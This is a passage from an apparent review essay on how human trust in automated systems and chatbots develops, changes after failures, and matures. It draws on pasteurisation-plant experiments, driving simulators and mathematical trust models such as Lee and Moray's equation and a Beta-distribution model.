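Neither large study of these posts can show how common such feelings were, because both sampled only people who chose to use the campaign's hashtag and so missed users who switched to GPT-5 without minding. Lai's sample also came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. Users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o included their relationship with it and doubts about whether its replacement was adequate.

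This attachment can be calibrated only if there is something to compare it with. Grief has no accuracy rate, but attachment usually comes with beliefs that can be right or wrong. Suppose a woman talks to GPT-4o every evening about a dispute with her landlord. She may believe that it will still be available next month, that talking to it makes her less anxious, and that its advice about her lease is sound. The first belief was wrong if she held it in July 2025. She could check the second by recording how she sleeps, and the third by asking a lawyer.

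These beliefs need separate evidence, but a strong attachment can make them hard to keep apart. The woman may come to think the advice is sound because the conversations are comforting. If so, an update that made the model more agreeable would raise her trust in its legal advice even if the advice got worse, because she would more often get the answer that the landlord was in the wrong.

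## The order in which trust in automation develops

Trust in a machine might develop in a regular order even if Lewicki and Bunker's stages don't fit machines well. The best-known proposed order comes from research on couples. In 1985 the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna proposed that trust between partners is based first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith.

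### From couples to machines

Rempel and his co-authors divided trust in a partner into predictability, dependability and faith. Suppose a woman has been seeing a man for two months. He has always phoned when he was going to be late, so she expects him to phone if he is late tonight. This is predictability, which comes from his consistent behaviour. After a year she thinks of him as a reliable person. This is dependability, which concerns his character rather than a particular habit, and she can judge it only after occasions when he could have let her down. If she then falls seriously ill, she can't tell from their past how he will behave. Faith is her confidence that he will look after her anyway. They wrote that faith lets people "go beyond the available evidence", though they thought it grew out of the other two.

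Bonnie Muir applied this sequence to machines in 1987 and 1994. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) sets out Muir's definitions. A machine is predictable if it acts consistently in a given situation. It is dependable if the operator can rely on the whole machine, not only on particular components. Faith is the operator's expectation that the machine will perform in situations its past behaviour doesn't cover. Muir expected operators' trust to develop in the same order as trust between couples.

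Muir combined the sequence with three expectations that the sociologist Bernard Barber described in 1983. People expect the natural and moral order to persist, others to be competent in their roles, and those with a duty of care to put other people's interests first. In her scheme, each expectation can rest on any of the three levels. An operator might think that a pump has worked competently so far, that it is a competent machine, or that it will stay competent in conditions she hasn't seen.

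Faith means something different when the term is applied to machines. A woman who falls ill expects her partner to care about her. Muir called faith in a machine "faith in motives", but an operator can expect a pump to cope with new conditions without thinking that it has motives.

### Muir and Moray's milk plant

Muir and Neville Moray tested the sequence with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and published the results in 1996. In the version that Jieun Lee later rebuilt, a pump sends raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk is discarded, and cooler milk returns to the start. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. She controls the heating by hand and can either set the pump's rate herself or leave it to an automatic controller.

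The experimenters varied how accurately the pump delivered the requested rate and how accurately the display showed the pump's actual rate. Each could be correct, off by a constant amount, or off by an amount that changed unpredictably, which gave nine versions of the plant. The operators were graduate students, some with experience of process control or thermodynamics and others from engineering.

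After each session, operators rated how far they could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment (predictability), how far they could count on it to do its job (dependability), and how well they thought it would cope with other conditions in the future (faith). They also rated how much they trusted the pump. Muir and Moray then used regression to find which of the first three ratings best predicted trust at different points in the operators' experience.

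Muir and Moray (1996) found the reverse of what Muir had expected. Faith was the best predictor of trust early on, then dependability, and finally predictability. Researchers have cited this result widely, often as evidence that trust in machines develops in the opposite order from trust in people.

The result is narrower than that, because the regression compares operators with one another. Suppose nine operators have just finished their first session. None of them knows the pump well, so they all rate its predictability at 30 out of 100. Their ratings of faith range from 20 to 90, and each operator's trust rating equals their faith rating. Faith then predicts trust perfectly, while predictability doesn't predict it at all, because a rating that is the same for everyone can't explain why some people trust the pump more than others. Yet every operator might trust the pump more if it became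 easier to predict.

The correlation also doesn't show that new operators had much faith in the pump, because an operator who rates both faith and trust at 20 contributes to it just as one who rates both at 90 does. So faith can come first, in Muir and Moray's sense, even if newcomers don't expect much of machines.

Muir and Moray also compared two of Barber's expectations and found that competence predicted trust better than responsibility did. When Jieun Lee repeated the comparison, responsibility was the better predictor in almost every version of the plant. The wording of the questions may explain why the results differed. For competence, operators judged whether the pump performed its function properly and produced the requested flow. For responsibility, they judged whether it did the task it was designed to do and maintained the volume in the system. Barber defined responsibility as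 a duty to put someone else's interests first. A pump has no such duty, so the responsibility question became a second question about performance.

### Three experiments at Tsukuba

Jieun Lee tried to replicate the faith-first result at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. She recruited 12 male students, trained them on the rebuilt plant, and gave each of them all nine versions. Three students let the main vat run empty and crashed the plant, so she analysed only the other nine. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating accounted for on its own.

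| When students gave the ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After the plant with no errors | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points. Faith was not the best predictor at the start, and predictability did not overtake dependability later. Because there were only nine students, the exact percentages mean little. At two of the points, the ratings of predictability and dependability were also so closely correlated that the regression could not reliably separate their effects.

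The wording of the questions favours dependability. Asking how far someone can count on a pump to do its job is very close to asking how much they trust it, so the answers should correlate at any stage. This can't fully explain the different results, though, because Jieun Lee translated Muir and Moray's own questions into Japanese. The translation may have brought the dependability question closer in meaning to the trust question, or moved the faith question further from it.

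She suggests that the difference arose because automation became more familiar to the general public in the decades between the experiments. She also suggests that the students found manual control hard, lost confidence in themselves and so depended on the automatic pump. They used it 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study. Her third experiment makes this second explanation less likely, because the ten engineering students whose results she analysed used the automatic pump only 27% of the time, and dependability was again the best predictor at most points. Faith was the best predictor when students felt that they understood how all the parts of the plant worked, which is surprising if people rely on faith before they understand a machine.

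The replication also differed from the original in the participants' country and in some of the plant's settings. In the first experiment, some students never noticed the pump's errors, and most of the others could not tell whether the pump or the display was at fault. These differences make it hard to say why faith no longer came first, but a sequence that depends on them does not describe how people come to trust machines in general.

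In her second experiment, which involved cars instead of milk, 56 drivers aged 19 to 75 used a simulator in which the car steered and controlled its speed while they supervised it. Half learned beforehand what could make the system stop working, such as heavy fog or a broken sensor, and the others learned only that it would sometimes hand back control. Drivers answered the questions after the instructions, after a practice drive and after each of four trials. In the third trial, the system stopped working on a bend and they had to take over.

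Dependability was the best predictor of trust at 11 of the 12 measurement points (six per group). The exception was after the practice drive in the less informed group, where faith was the best predictor. After the instructions, predictability helped to predict trust only among drivers who had learned the details. This fits the idea that people base their trust on the information they have. However, the result comes from comparing separate regressions on 28 people each, where small differences can change which ratings the procedure keeps. The thesis also prints the same question for faith and dependability. This may be a misprint, but if the drivers saw the same question twice in Japanese, the experiment could not distinguish faith from dependability.

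### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three bases. Performance is what a system does and how well it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. For Nadia's prescription checker, performance includes how many dangerous combinations it has caught, and process includes how it compares a new prescription with its list of interactions. Its purpose is to prevent harm from drug combinations.

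Lee and See match these bases to Rempel's terms. The nearest of Lewicki and Bunker's stages are added in the last column.

| Basis of trust in automation | Rempel's term | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Predictability | Knowledge-based trust |
| Process | Dependability | Knowledge-based trust |
| Purpose | Faith | Identification-based trust |

The table leaves out calculus-based trust because couples in Rempel's account start by learning how their partner behaves, not by working out what the other person stands to lose, as colleagues do in Lewicki and Bunker's. Knowledge-based trust appears twice because knowing someone well enough to predict them can include knowing both their habits and their character.

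Process and dependability are also less alike than the table suggests. People infer a partner's dependability from past behaviour, but a user can learn a program's process by reading about its method. The user may understand the method completely and still conclude that the program isn't dependable. The line between performance and process is unclear too, because Lee and See include predictability in their definition of performance but classify it as process when they summarise a 1967 study.

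The match is weakest for purpose. The woman needs years with her partner before she has faith in him, whereas Nadia can learn the checker's purpose from the first page of its manual. Nadia can also know the purpose without sharing it. If she learned that the hospital had bought the checker mainly to reduce its legal costs, she would know more about the checker's purpose but might identify with that purpose less.

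This weakness helps to explain Muir and Moray's result. Lee and See treat the three bases as levels of abstraction, not stages, so a person can start from whichever level she knows something about. Muir and Moray's operators had read what the automation was for before they had seen much of what it did, so, according to Lee and See, they began with high trust based on purpose. Performance could matter only after they had watched the pump for a while.

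People also sometimes have to trust each other before they have any history together, as members of a temporary group do. Lee and See also cite research on online teams in which all the types of trust appeared at the beginning instead of one after another. In a study by Stephan Lewandowsky and co-authors (2000), operators could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, though the same program ran the pump in both cases. Their trust developed in a similar way whether they thought the partner was a machine or a person. These findings suggest that the order in which trust develops depends more on the circumstances in which people meet a partner than on whether the partner is a machine.

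Other evidence supports the order Muir expected. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workers adapting to new technology in the 1980s, found that their trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology operated, and finally on faith. Lee and See can explain this order too, since workers who learn a system by using it see its performance first. But because their account can explain either order after the fact, it needs a stricter test. Researchers could give one group of new users a system's record of past results, another an explanation of how it works, and a third only a statement of what it is for. Lee and See's account implies that trust should begin from a different basis in each group.

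### Whether the three bases are distinct

An order among the three bases makes sense only if people can tell them apart. Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurisation experiment offers some evidence that they can. According to Lee and See, participants rated the plant on a separate scale for each basis. Changes in the plant's performance affected the performance rating most, while the presence of a fault affected the process rating most. If all three ratings had reflected one general opinion, they should have responded in much the same way.

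In 2017, Chancey and co-authors built a questionnaire for the three bases of trust. Its reliability items measure performance, its understandability items measure process, and its faith items measure purpose. Researchers later analyzed the answers of 129 students from four simulated-flight experiments, in which the students steered while an imperfect alarm monitored the engine gauges. The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers group together as a theory predicts. The answers fitted three distinct groups, each of which also reflected a more general trust in the alarm.

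In one of the four experiments, a harder steering task lowered the ratings of performance and process but left the purpose ratings unchanged. This makes sense because a busy student may find an alarm less helpful and harder to follow but has no reason to change her mind about what it is for.

These results support three kinds of judgement but don't show that any of them comes first, and they come from one simple type of automation. Cui and colleagues found that answers fitted only two dimensions before use and three afterwards, so new users may not yet distinguish all three kinds. If so, asking which comes first would be partly a mistake, because the three would separate as people gained experience.

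The same analysis found that this questionnaire was only weakly related to the more widely used one, which measures trust and distrust. A study that uses the trust and distrust questionnaire can show whether trust rises, but not which basis the trust rests on.

### What newcomers expect of machines

People may have early faith in automation because they expect machines to be nearly perfect. Proctor (2023), in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, cites evidence from Mary Dzindolet and co-authors (2003) that people initially trust automated systems more than they trust other people. He suggests that this trust rests on faith, because users have no experience to base it on. He also cites Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), who found that failures damage trust in machines more than trust in people, as one would expect if people had thought the machine wouldn't fail.

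People with high expectations of a machine don't always use it. In a 2002 study that Lee and See describe, Dzindolet and co-authors found that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated ones unused. People who expected perfection could reject a useful aid when they found it made mistakes.

Several studies found that newcomers were more cautious. Jieun Lee asked 56 drivers whether they trusted the automated car. Only half of them, 28, said yes after reading the instructions but before driving it. This rose to 34 after the practice drive and 47 after the second trial, fell to 43 after the car handed back control, then recovered to 46. Most of the drivers who changed their minds did so after seeing the car work.

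Proctor reports a similar rise in trials that Jaguar Land Rover ran between 2016 and 2018 using a self-driving pod with a top speed of about 6 mph. Twenty people took eight four-minute trips each and rated their trust after every trip. Their average trust rose steadily. Six others took 24 trips over three days, and their trust rose fastest on the first few trips but was still rising on the third day. If these passengers had expected near perfection at first, their ratings would have had little room to rise.

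In another of the trials, 40 people spent 32 minutes in the pod, taking either eight short trips or four long ones. Those who took the short trips reported more trust, perhaps because each completed trip reassured them. But they also filled in the questionnaire twice as often, which might itself have changed their answers. The trials were small, and the carmaker designed them as pilots for further research.

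Professional experience can also raise trust. Lee and See describe a 1996 study by Victor Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students, who tended to distrust it and had more confidence in themselves. Zuboff likewise found that factory operators who had already worked with computer systems were more willing to trust them. Both findings are evidence against the idea that people generally begin with too much trust and lose it through experience, because the less experienced groups were less trusting.

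These findings conflict less if expectations depend on the kind of machine and what is at stake. Someone may think computers rarely make arithmetic mistakes and still hesitate to sit alone in a pod driving towards a wall. Proctor similarly says that the type of automation and the perceived risk probably affect initial trust. A high opinion of machines in general is also weaker than trust in a particular machine, which requires the person to have something to lose.

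Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, which gives newcomers another reason for caution. In Ding and colleagues' chatbot study, participants' initial trust was fairly positive, but they did not expect anything close to perfection. This is only indirect evidence about first contact, since by 2026 many participants in such a study will have used another chatbot. They already have some idea of how chatbots fail, so their trust in a new one can rest partly on performance even in the first session.

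## How successes and failures change trust

When researchers ask people to rate their trust in a system after every use, the ratings tend to rise slightly after a success and fall by more after a failure. Researchers have also written equations that predict how quickly trust recovers from a failure and where it eventually settles.

### Lee and Moray's equation

In Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurization experiment, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to these ratings:

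T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is trust after trial t, and T(t−1) is trust after the trial before. The constant φ₁ sets how much of the earlier trust carries over.
- P(t) is the plant's performance, measured as its output divided by its input. A₁ is the weight of performance, and φ₂ sets how much the previous trial's performance still matters.
- F(t) is the fault in that trial, or zero if there was none. A₂ is the weight of a fault, and φ₃ sets how much a fault in the previous trial still matters.
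- a(t) is random variation that the other terms don't explain.

Performance and faults have separate terms because one can change without the other. An operator who notices a faulty pump may compensate for it and produce almost as much as usual, but still trust the pump less.

As a made-up example, suppose that φ₁ is 0.7, A₁ is 3 and A₂ is −2, and leave out the random variation and the two terms for the previous trial's performance and fault. If performance stays at 0.9, trust stays at 9, because 0.7 × 9 + 3 × 0.9 = 9. A fault of size 1 that doesn't affect output lowers trust to 7. Trust then climbs to 7.6, 8.0 and 8.3 over the next three trials, and reaches about 8.7 after five. Trust therefore falls at once but takes several trials to recover. John Lee's thesis describes a similar pattern, in which the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials.

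The equation includes terms from only one trial back because adding terms from two or three trials back did not improve its fit, as Raeth and Reising (1998) explain in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*. Operators' trust after the last trial already reflected the trials before it, so this doesn't mean they forgot the older ones. Raeth and Reising adapted the equation for fighter pilots by averaging over more of the past and adding a term for danger. They thought combat required these changes but had no new trust ratings to support them.

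Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray neither explained nor tested their assumption that the effects of past trust, performance and faults add together. They also think the equation may apply only to this experiment, because it needs plant-specific measures of performance and faults. In Lee's thesis, a related equation that combined trust with self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers.

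### Whether failures count for more than successes

Yang and colleagues describe three patterns in how trust changes. Continuity means trust after an interaction depends on trust before it. Negativity bias means a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Stabilization means the average person's trust settles with repeated use of the same system.

The early evidence for negativity bias came from systems that seldom failed. Lee and Moray's participants experienced two pump faults in the 50 trials after training, and those in a 2012 study by Manzey and co-authors experienced one or two failures and 20 successes. These failures might have stood out because they were rare. In Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment, the automated aid gave some participants 12 wrong recommendations out of 40. Trust still changed more after a wrong recommendation than after a right one. The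 table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Participant's final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell most when participants gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one, and less when they ignored the wrong advice and kept their right answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because people judged the same kind of error more harshly when it led to a bad result. They also found a contrast effect, in which people compared the aid with themselves, so a right recommendation raised trust more if their own first answer had been wrong.

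Yang and colleagues conclude that people are only partly rational in how they adjust their trust, but the participants' adjustments can be partly defended. Someone who rejects wrong advice learns that she can catch some of the aid's errors, so those errors threaten her less. If the aid recognises a picture that she didn't, it has helped her where she needed help. Both facts bear on whether the aid will help her achieve her goals, which is what trust is about in Lee and See's definition. Her adjustments are biases only if her trust rating is meant to estimate how often the aid is right.

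It is also hard to tell from the size of the changes whether people give failures too much weight. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and a user's trust is steady at 80, matching the aid's reliability. In ten trials her trust will typically rise eight times and fall twice, so each fall must be four times as large as each rise for her trust to stay at 80. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, when participants were right both before and after seeing the recommendation, the fall after a wrong one was about three times the rise after a right one. Someone who judged the aid fairly could have changed her ratings by similar amounts.

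Final trust ratings are a better test of negativity bias. After 40 trials, participants whose aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time rated their trust at 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 on average. If a rating of 80 means "right 80% of the time", these ratings are about 13, 6 and 8 points below the aid's reliability, which suggests a mild negativity bias. But the 80% group averaged only 54.1 and 55.9 on two standard questionnaires afterwards, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask about trust.

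The differences between the groups seem to have come from the number of failures, since people with a less reliable aid didn't react more strongly to each one. If every success added 1.5 points and every failure took away 4, the 90% aid's 36 successes and 4 failures would raise trust by 38 points, and the 70% aid's 28 successes and 12 failures would lower it by 6. The groups would finish 44 points apart, but they actually finished 25 points apart, perhaps because ratings that are already high have less room to rise.

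### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang built the three regularities into a model that predicts a person's trust from the system's record. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* gives its form. The model treats each trust rating, from 0 to 1, as a draw from a Beta distribution, a probability curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Their starting values represent the person's good and bad experiences with automation in general. Each success then adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a separate fixed amount to β. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, α / (α + β).

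Suppose the pharmacist Nadia starts using her prescription checker with α at 8 and β at 2, so her trust is 0.80. A success adds 1 to α, and a failure adds 5 to β.

| Nadia's experience so far | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 20 successes | 28 | 2 | 0.93 |
| The same, then one failure | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |
| The same, then 20 more successes | 48 | 7 | 0.87 |
| The same, then another 50 successes | 98 | 7 | 0.93 |

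One failure undoes the effect of 20 successes, and Nadia needs 70 more successes to get back to 0.93. This is because a failure counts five times as much as a success, and because each new result has less effect as the total of α and β grows. Her first 20 successes raised her trust by 13 points out of 100, but the 20 after the failure raised it by only 7. Trust stabilizes in the model for the same reason, since after thousands of prescriptions a single result hardly changes it.

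Trust can settle at the wrong level. Suppose the checker is right 95% of the time. In every 20 prescriptions, its 19 successes add 19 to α and its one failure adds 5 to β, so Nadia's trust approaches 19 / 24, or about 0.79. Her trust will stay near that level however long she uses the checker, which is too low if trust and accuracy share a scale.

More generally, if a system is right with probability r, a success adds s and a failure adds f, trust settles at

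rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

This equals r only when s and f are equal, unless the system is always right or always wrong, in which case the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the person ends up undertrusting the system if failures count for more, or overtrusting it if successes do. A weight of 5 for failures is higher than Yang and colleagues' results suggest. If their participants' trust had settled by the last trial, the averages of 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 would imply that a failure counted for between 1.4 and 2.0 times as much as a success.

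In Lee and Moray's equation, the effect of an old fault fades with every trial. The Beta model counts a fault the same however old it is, although later results dilute its effect. The order of successes and failures therefore makes no difference in the Beta model, and Nadia's trust would be the same after 20 successes followed by a failure as after a failure followed by 20 successes.

The disagreement matters most when a system's reliability changes. Suppose Nadia has used the checker 1,000 times at 95% accuracy, and then an update reduces its accuracy to 70%. With the weights above, the Beta model predicts that her trust will fall from 0.79 to only 0.72 over the next 100 prescriptions. It predicts that a new colleague who starts with α at 8 and β at 2 and sees the same 100 prescriptions will end up at 0.34, close to the 0.32 where both of them would eventually settle. Under Lee and Moray's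 equation, Nadia's long experience would not slow her adjustment in this way, because the old successes would soon stop affecting her trust. Researchers would need more than the 40 to 100 trials used in most of these experiments to tell the two models apart, ideally with a change in reliability partway through.

### Differences between users

Equations fitted to average ratings can hide large differences between people. The research that supplied the exact Beta model also fitted it to each of 130 participants separately. The participants steered a marker on a screen while an automated detector indicated whether drone photographs showed a threat. They could accept the detector's answer or switch screens to check the photographs, which took time away from steering. Each person did 100 trials with a detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time.

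The researchers grouped participants by how high their trust was and how well the model predicted it. The largest group, 91 people whom the researchers called Bayesian decision makers, had fairly high trust that the model predicted closely. The 25 disbelievers had low trust throughout. The 14 oscillators' ratings swung so widely that the model predicted them poorly.

Among the Bayesian decision makers, successes had a slightly larger average weight than failures (2.21 against 1.88). Across all 130 participants, failures had the larger average weight (2.57 against 1.64), but only because of the 25 disbelievers, whose weights averaged 6.48 for a failure and 0.43 for a success. Negativity bias in the model's weights may therefore describe a minority of users better than the majority.

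Failures could still lower a typical user's trust by more than successes raised it. Someone with the Bayesian group's average values would start with a trust of 64 out of 100. A first success would raise it by about 0.22 points, while a first failure would lower it by about 0.33. The failure has a larger effect despite its smaller weight because trust above the midpoint has further to fall than to rise.

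The disbelievers followed the detector without checking in only 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian decision makers. Their extra checking didn't make them significantly better at finding threats, and it hurt their steering. They scored 963 points overall, against 1,082 for the Bayesian group.

Still, whether so much checking made sense depended on the detector's answer. The least reliable version was right 62% of the time. It signalled danger 44 times and was right 8 times (18%), and it signalled that the scene was clear 56 times and was right 54 times (96%). Someone looking for threats would have done best to doubt its danger signals and trust its clear ones. Participants gave one rating for the detector as a whole after each trial, so the ratings can't show whether anyone had learned this.

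Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) sorted users differently in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*. They showed participants recruited online a recording of a simulated car driving through ten intersections. Participants could press a key to show that they wanted to take over. At most intersections the car slowed smoothly from more than 60 metres away. When driving less reliably, it braked hard within 25 metres of the stop line.

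Liu and colleagues divided 138 of these participants into two groups. The 102 "confident" people began with more trust than the 36 "skeptical" people, lost it more slowly when the car braked late, and had more of it afterwards. In both studies, a minority reacted to failures much more strongly than the rest, though the two studies' groups don't match exactly.

These types may be convenient divisions of a continuous range. Liu and colleagues chose two groups because that number separated the data most cleanly. The drone researchers chose three and defined the oscillators largely as people whose ratings the model failed to predict. Each participant used only one system, so neither study shows whether someone skeptical of a car would also be skeptical of a medical program.

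Separate equations for the confident and skeptical groups reduced the error in predicting trust by about 30% compared with one equation for everyone. Grouping people by age, gender or driving style helped much less. However, the researchers had assigned people to the two groups using ratings from the whole drive, including ones that the equations then predicted. A car with a new driver would have less data and would probably predict her trust less accurately.

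### Recovery after a malfunction

Trust generally recovers if the system goes back to working well. Liu and colleagues found that it recovered more slowly than it had first grown, and suggest this was because people had by then realised the car could make mistakes. The Beta model also predicts slower recovery, as Nadia's case shows, but for the simpler reason that each success counts for less in a longer record.

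Researchers at Ulm University studied recovery more closely in two driving-simulator experiments, published in 2019. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a car that could overtake by itself drove them along a motorway. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 on several questions before the drive and after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway through. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped safely at the side of the road.

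In the group without a malfunction, average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 over the seven manoeuvres. In the other group, it fell from 5.69 to 5.06 after the malfunction, rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre, and ended at 5.99. The two groups' final ratings did not differ significantly. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest lasting effect, but it showed no sign of the long recovery in Nadia's example.

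Trust may have recovered quickly because of the kind of failure involved. The failure was worrying, but nobody was hurt, and drivers saw that the car could stop itself safely when something went wrong. A model that treats every failure alike can't distinguish this failure from one in which the car leaves the road.

The car also asked all the drivers to take back control when it reached a situation it was not designed to handle. After the first request, average trust in the two groups combined fell from 5.52 to 5.28 and then returned to 5.52. Unlike a malfunction, a request shows that the car detected its own limit in time to warn the driver. It gives drivers a reason to trust the car less to drive in that situation, but perhaps more to warn them when it can't. A rating of trust in the whole car combines both kinds of trust.

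Trust fell after a second request at the end of the drive and hadn't recovered by the last rating. It went from 5.72 to 5.12 and then 5.02 in the group that had had no malfunction, and from 5.99 to 5.80 and then 5.50 in the other group. This surprised the researchers. Repeated requests may do more lasting damage, but participants gave only one more rating after the car resumed driving, so their trust may have recovered later.

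The second experiment tested whether it helps to tell drivers about malfunctions in advance. It had 47 participants in four groups, and two of the groups experienced a malfunction. The researchers had told one of these groups beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and make it stop. These drivers had also experienced such a stop in practice. The other group knew only that the car would go into a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

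| Group that experienced a malfunction | Before it | Just after it | After the next manoeuvre | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little advance information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Explanation and practice | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

After the malfunction, trust dipped significantly in the group with little information but not in the informed group. Learning about the car's weakness also didn't significantly lower drivers' trust at the start. These results fit the idea that trust falls when a system does worse than people expect, since the informed drivers already knew that glare could stop the car.

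The evidence for this is fairly weak. The groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested whether each group's trust dipped, not whether one dip was larger than the other. It is also unclear whether the explanation or the practice helped. In the first experiment, drivers had experienced a malfunction during practice without any explanation, and their trust still fell by 0.63 when the car malfunctioned again. This suggests that the explanation mattered, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

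### Explanations, fixes and apologies

Drivers in these experiments had to keep using the car, but many users can stop using a system after it fails. Suppose Nadia uses her prescription checker only while her trust in it is above 0.85. After the failure, her trust is 0.80, so she goes back to checking everything by hand. She sees none of the 70 successes that would have restored her trust, so it stays at 0.80 even if the checker is now perfect. She could avoid this by letting the checker run in the background and comparing its answers with her own. The operators in Lee's thesis similarly monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it.

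Designers can also try to restore trust with messages. Researchers have had machines apologise, express regret, deny fault, explain the error or promise to do better. How such messages should affect trust depends on what the user can learn from them about the system's future performance. As with a broken promise between people, the user can consider whether the cause is likely to recur.

Suppose the checker misses an interaction between two drugs, and Nadia then gets one of three messages. The first is only an apology from the checker. The second says that the interaction was missing from the checker's list. The third adds that the company has put the interaction on the list and checked the rest of the list against a national database.

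The apology doesn't help her predict how the checker will handle the next prescription. The baker who apologises to Marta may be ashamed and try harder, but the checker will run as it did before. The second message could make her trust more specific and better calibrated without raising it overall, because she learns to doubt the checker on interactions that may not be on its list and has less reason to doubt it on the rest.

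If the third message is true, the old failure is poor evidence about the new version of the program. In the Beta model, Nadia could reasonably subtract the 5 that the failure added to β, which would immediately raise her trust from 0.80 back to 0.93. A credible repair would have the same effect as 70 successes. But she would be relying on the company's word, and if the repair hadn't worked, the message would have caused overtrust.

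A message can affect trust even when it contains no such information. In their 2020 theory of how trust in human-robot teams becomes calibrated over time, De Visser and co-authors propose that people and machines build up relationship equity. If so, a large amount of it should soften the effect of a later failure. In the Beta model, a long record of success also softens that effect, but only because the record is evidence about performance. If relationship equity is more than such evidence, courtesy or an apology could also build it up.

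To test whether friendly messages reduce the loss of trust after a failure, researchers could give two groups a system with the same record of successes and failures, show friendly messages to only one group, and then make the system fail. If trust fell less in the group with the messages, those users would have kept more trust without any extra evidence that the system deserved it. This effect would be useful where people abandon a good system after one mistake, but it would also make users slower to notice that a system was getting worse.

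## Signs of mature trust

"Trust maturity" has no standard definition, and researchers have no agreed way to tell whether someone's trust has matured. They often measure how much a person trusts a system, and sometimes how well that trust matches what the system can do. Stable trust isn't necessarily mature, because trust tends to settle with repeated use whether or not it settles at the right level.

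### A definition of trust maturity

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, hold that relationships between people mature as they deal with each other more often, over a longer time, and through a wider variety of shared challenges. They also argue that trust and distrust can coexist in the same relationship.

In their framework, trust is a confident positive expectation about another person's conduct, and distrust is a confident negative one. Low trust differs from distrust because someone with low trust is unsure and hesitates, while someone with high distrust expects trouble and watches for it. New acquaintances usually have little of either because they know so little about each other. Lewicki and colleagues explain in their 2006 review that people gain reasons for both as they deal with each other in more areas of life and get to know each other better in each one.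 Whether you trust a colleague therefore depends on what you are trusting them to do.

These definitions are easier to apply to machines than the one Lewicki and Bunker adopted in 1996, because they concern conduct rather than motives. Nadia, the pharmacist, can be confident that her prescription checker will catch interactions between heart drugs, and equally confident that it will miss some involving drugs released this year, without believing that it has motives. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a person who uses a chatbot to write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. If the chatbot is good at poems and bad at references, they think this combination of high trust and high distrust is best.

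Trust maturity can then be defined as the degree to which a person's trust rests on varied experience, distinguishes what the system does well from what it does badly, and changes when the evidence changes. The first part comes from Lewicki, McAllister and Bies. The second combines their view of distrust with Lee and See's concepts of resolution and specificity. The third is needed because a system may change after a user has learned how it behaves. Nobody has tested this definition as a whole.

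Mature trust can be low, as when a pharmacist has tried a checker on many kinds of prescription and found it useless for all of them. Maturity also differs from calibration. A newcomer who has read an accurate test report may be calibrated on her first day, before she has any experience with the system. An experienced user may be badly calibrated for a week after an update, until she has seen enough to notice the change in performance.

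### Sandia's maturity model

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) has a similar name but grades how well developers have established and communicated an AI system's trustworthiness for a particular task. It rates five dimensions from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (addressed comprehensively): performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability.

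A high grade for performance means people know how well the system performs, not that it performs well. Suppose thorough tests show that Nadia's checker misses 40% of interactions involving new drugs. It could still reach level 4 if the developers had also measured everything else that matters for the task, estimated the uncertainty in their results, and tested how well pharmacists do when using it. A much better checker that nobody had tested would be at level 1.

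The model helps judge whether users have the information they need to develop mature trust, but it doesn't measure that trust either, since Nadia might never read the test results. The transparency dimension comes closest, because level 4 requires users to accurately understand how the system reaches its results, and developers have to test this with real users. But even users who understand a system well can rely on it too much.

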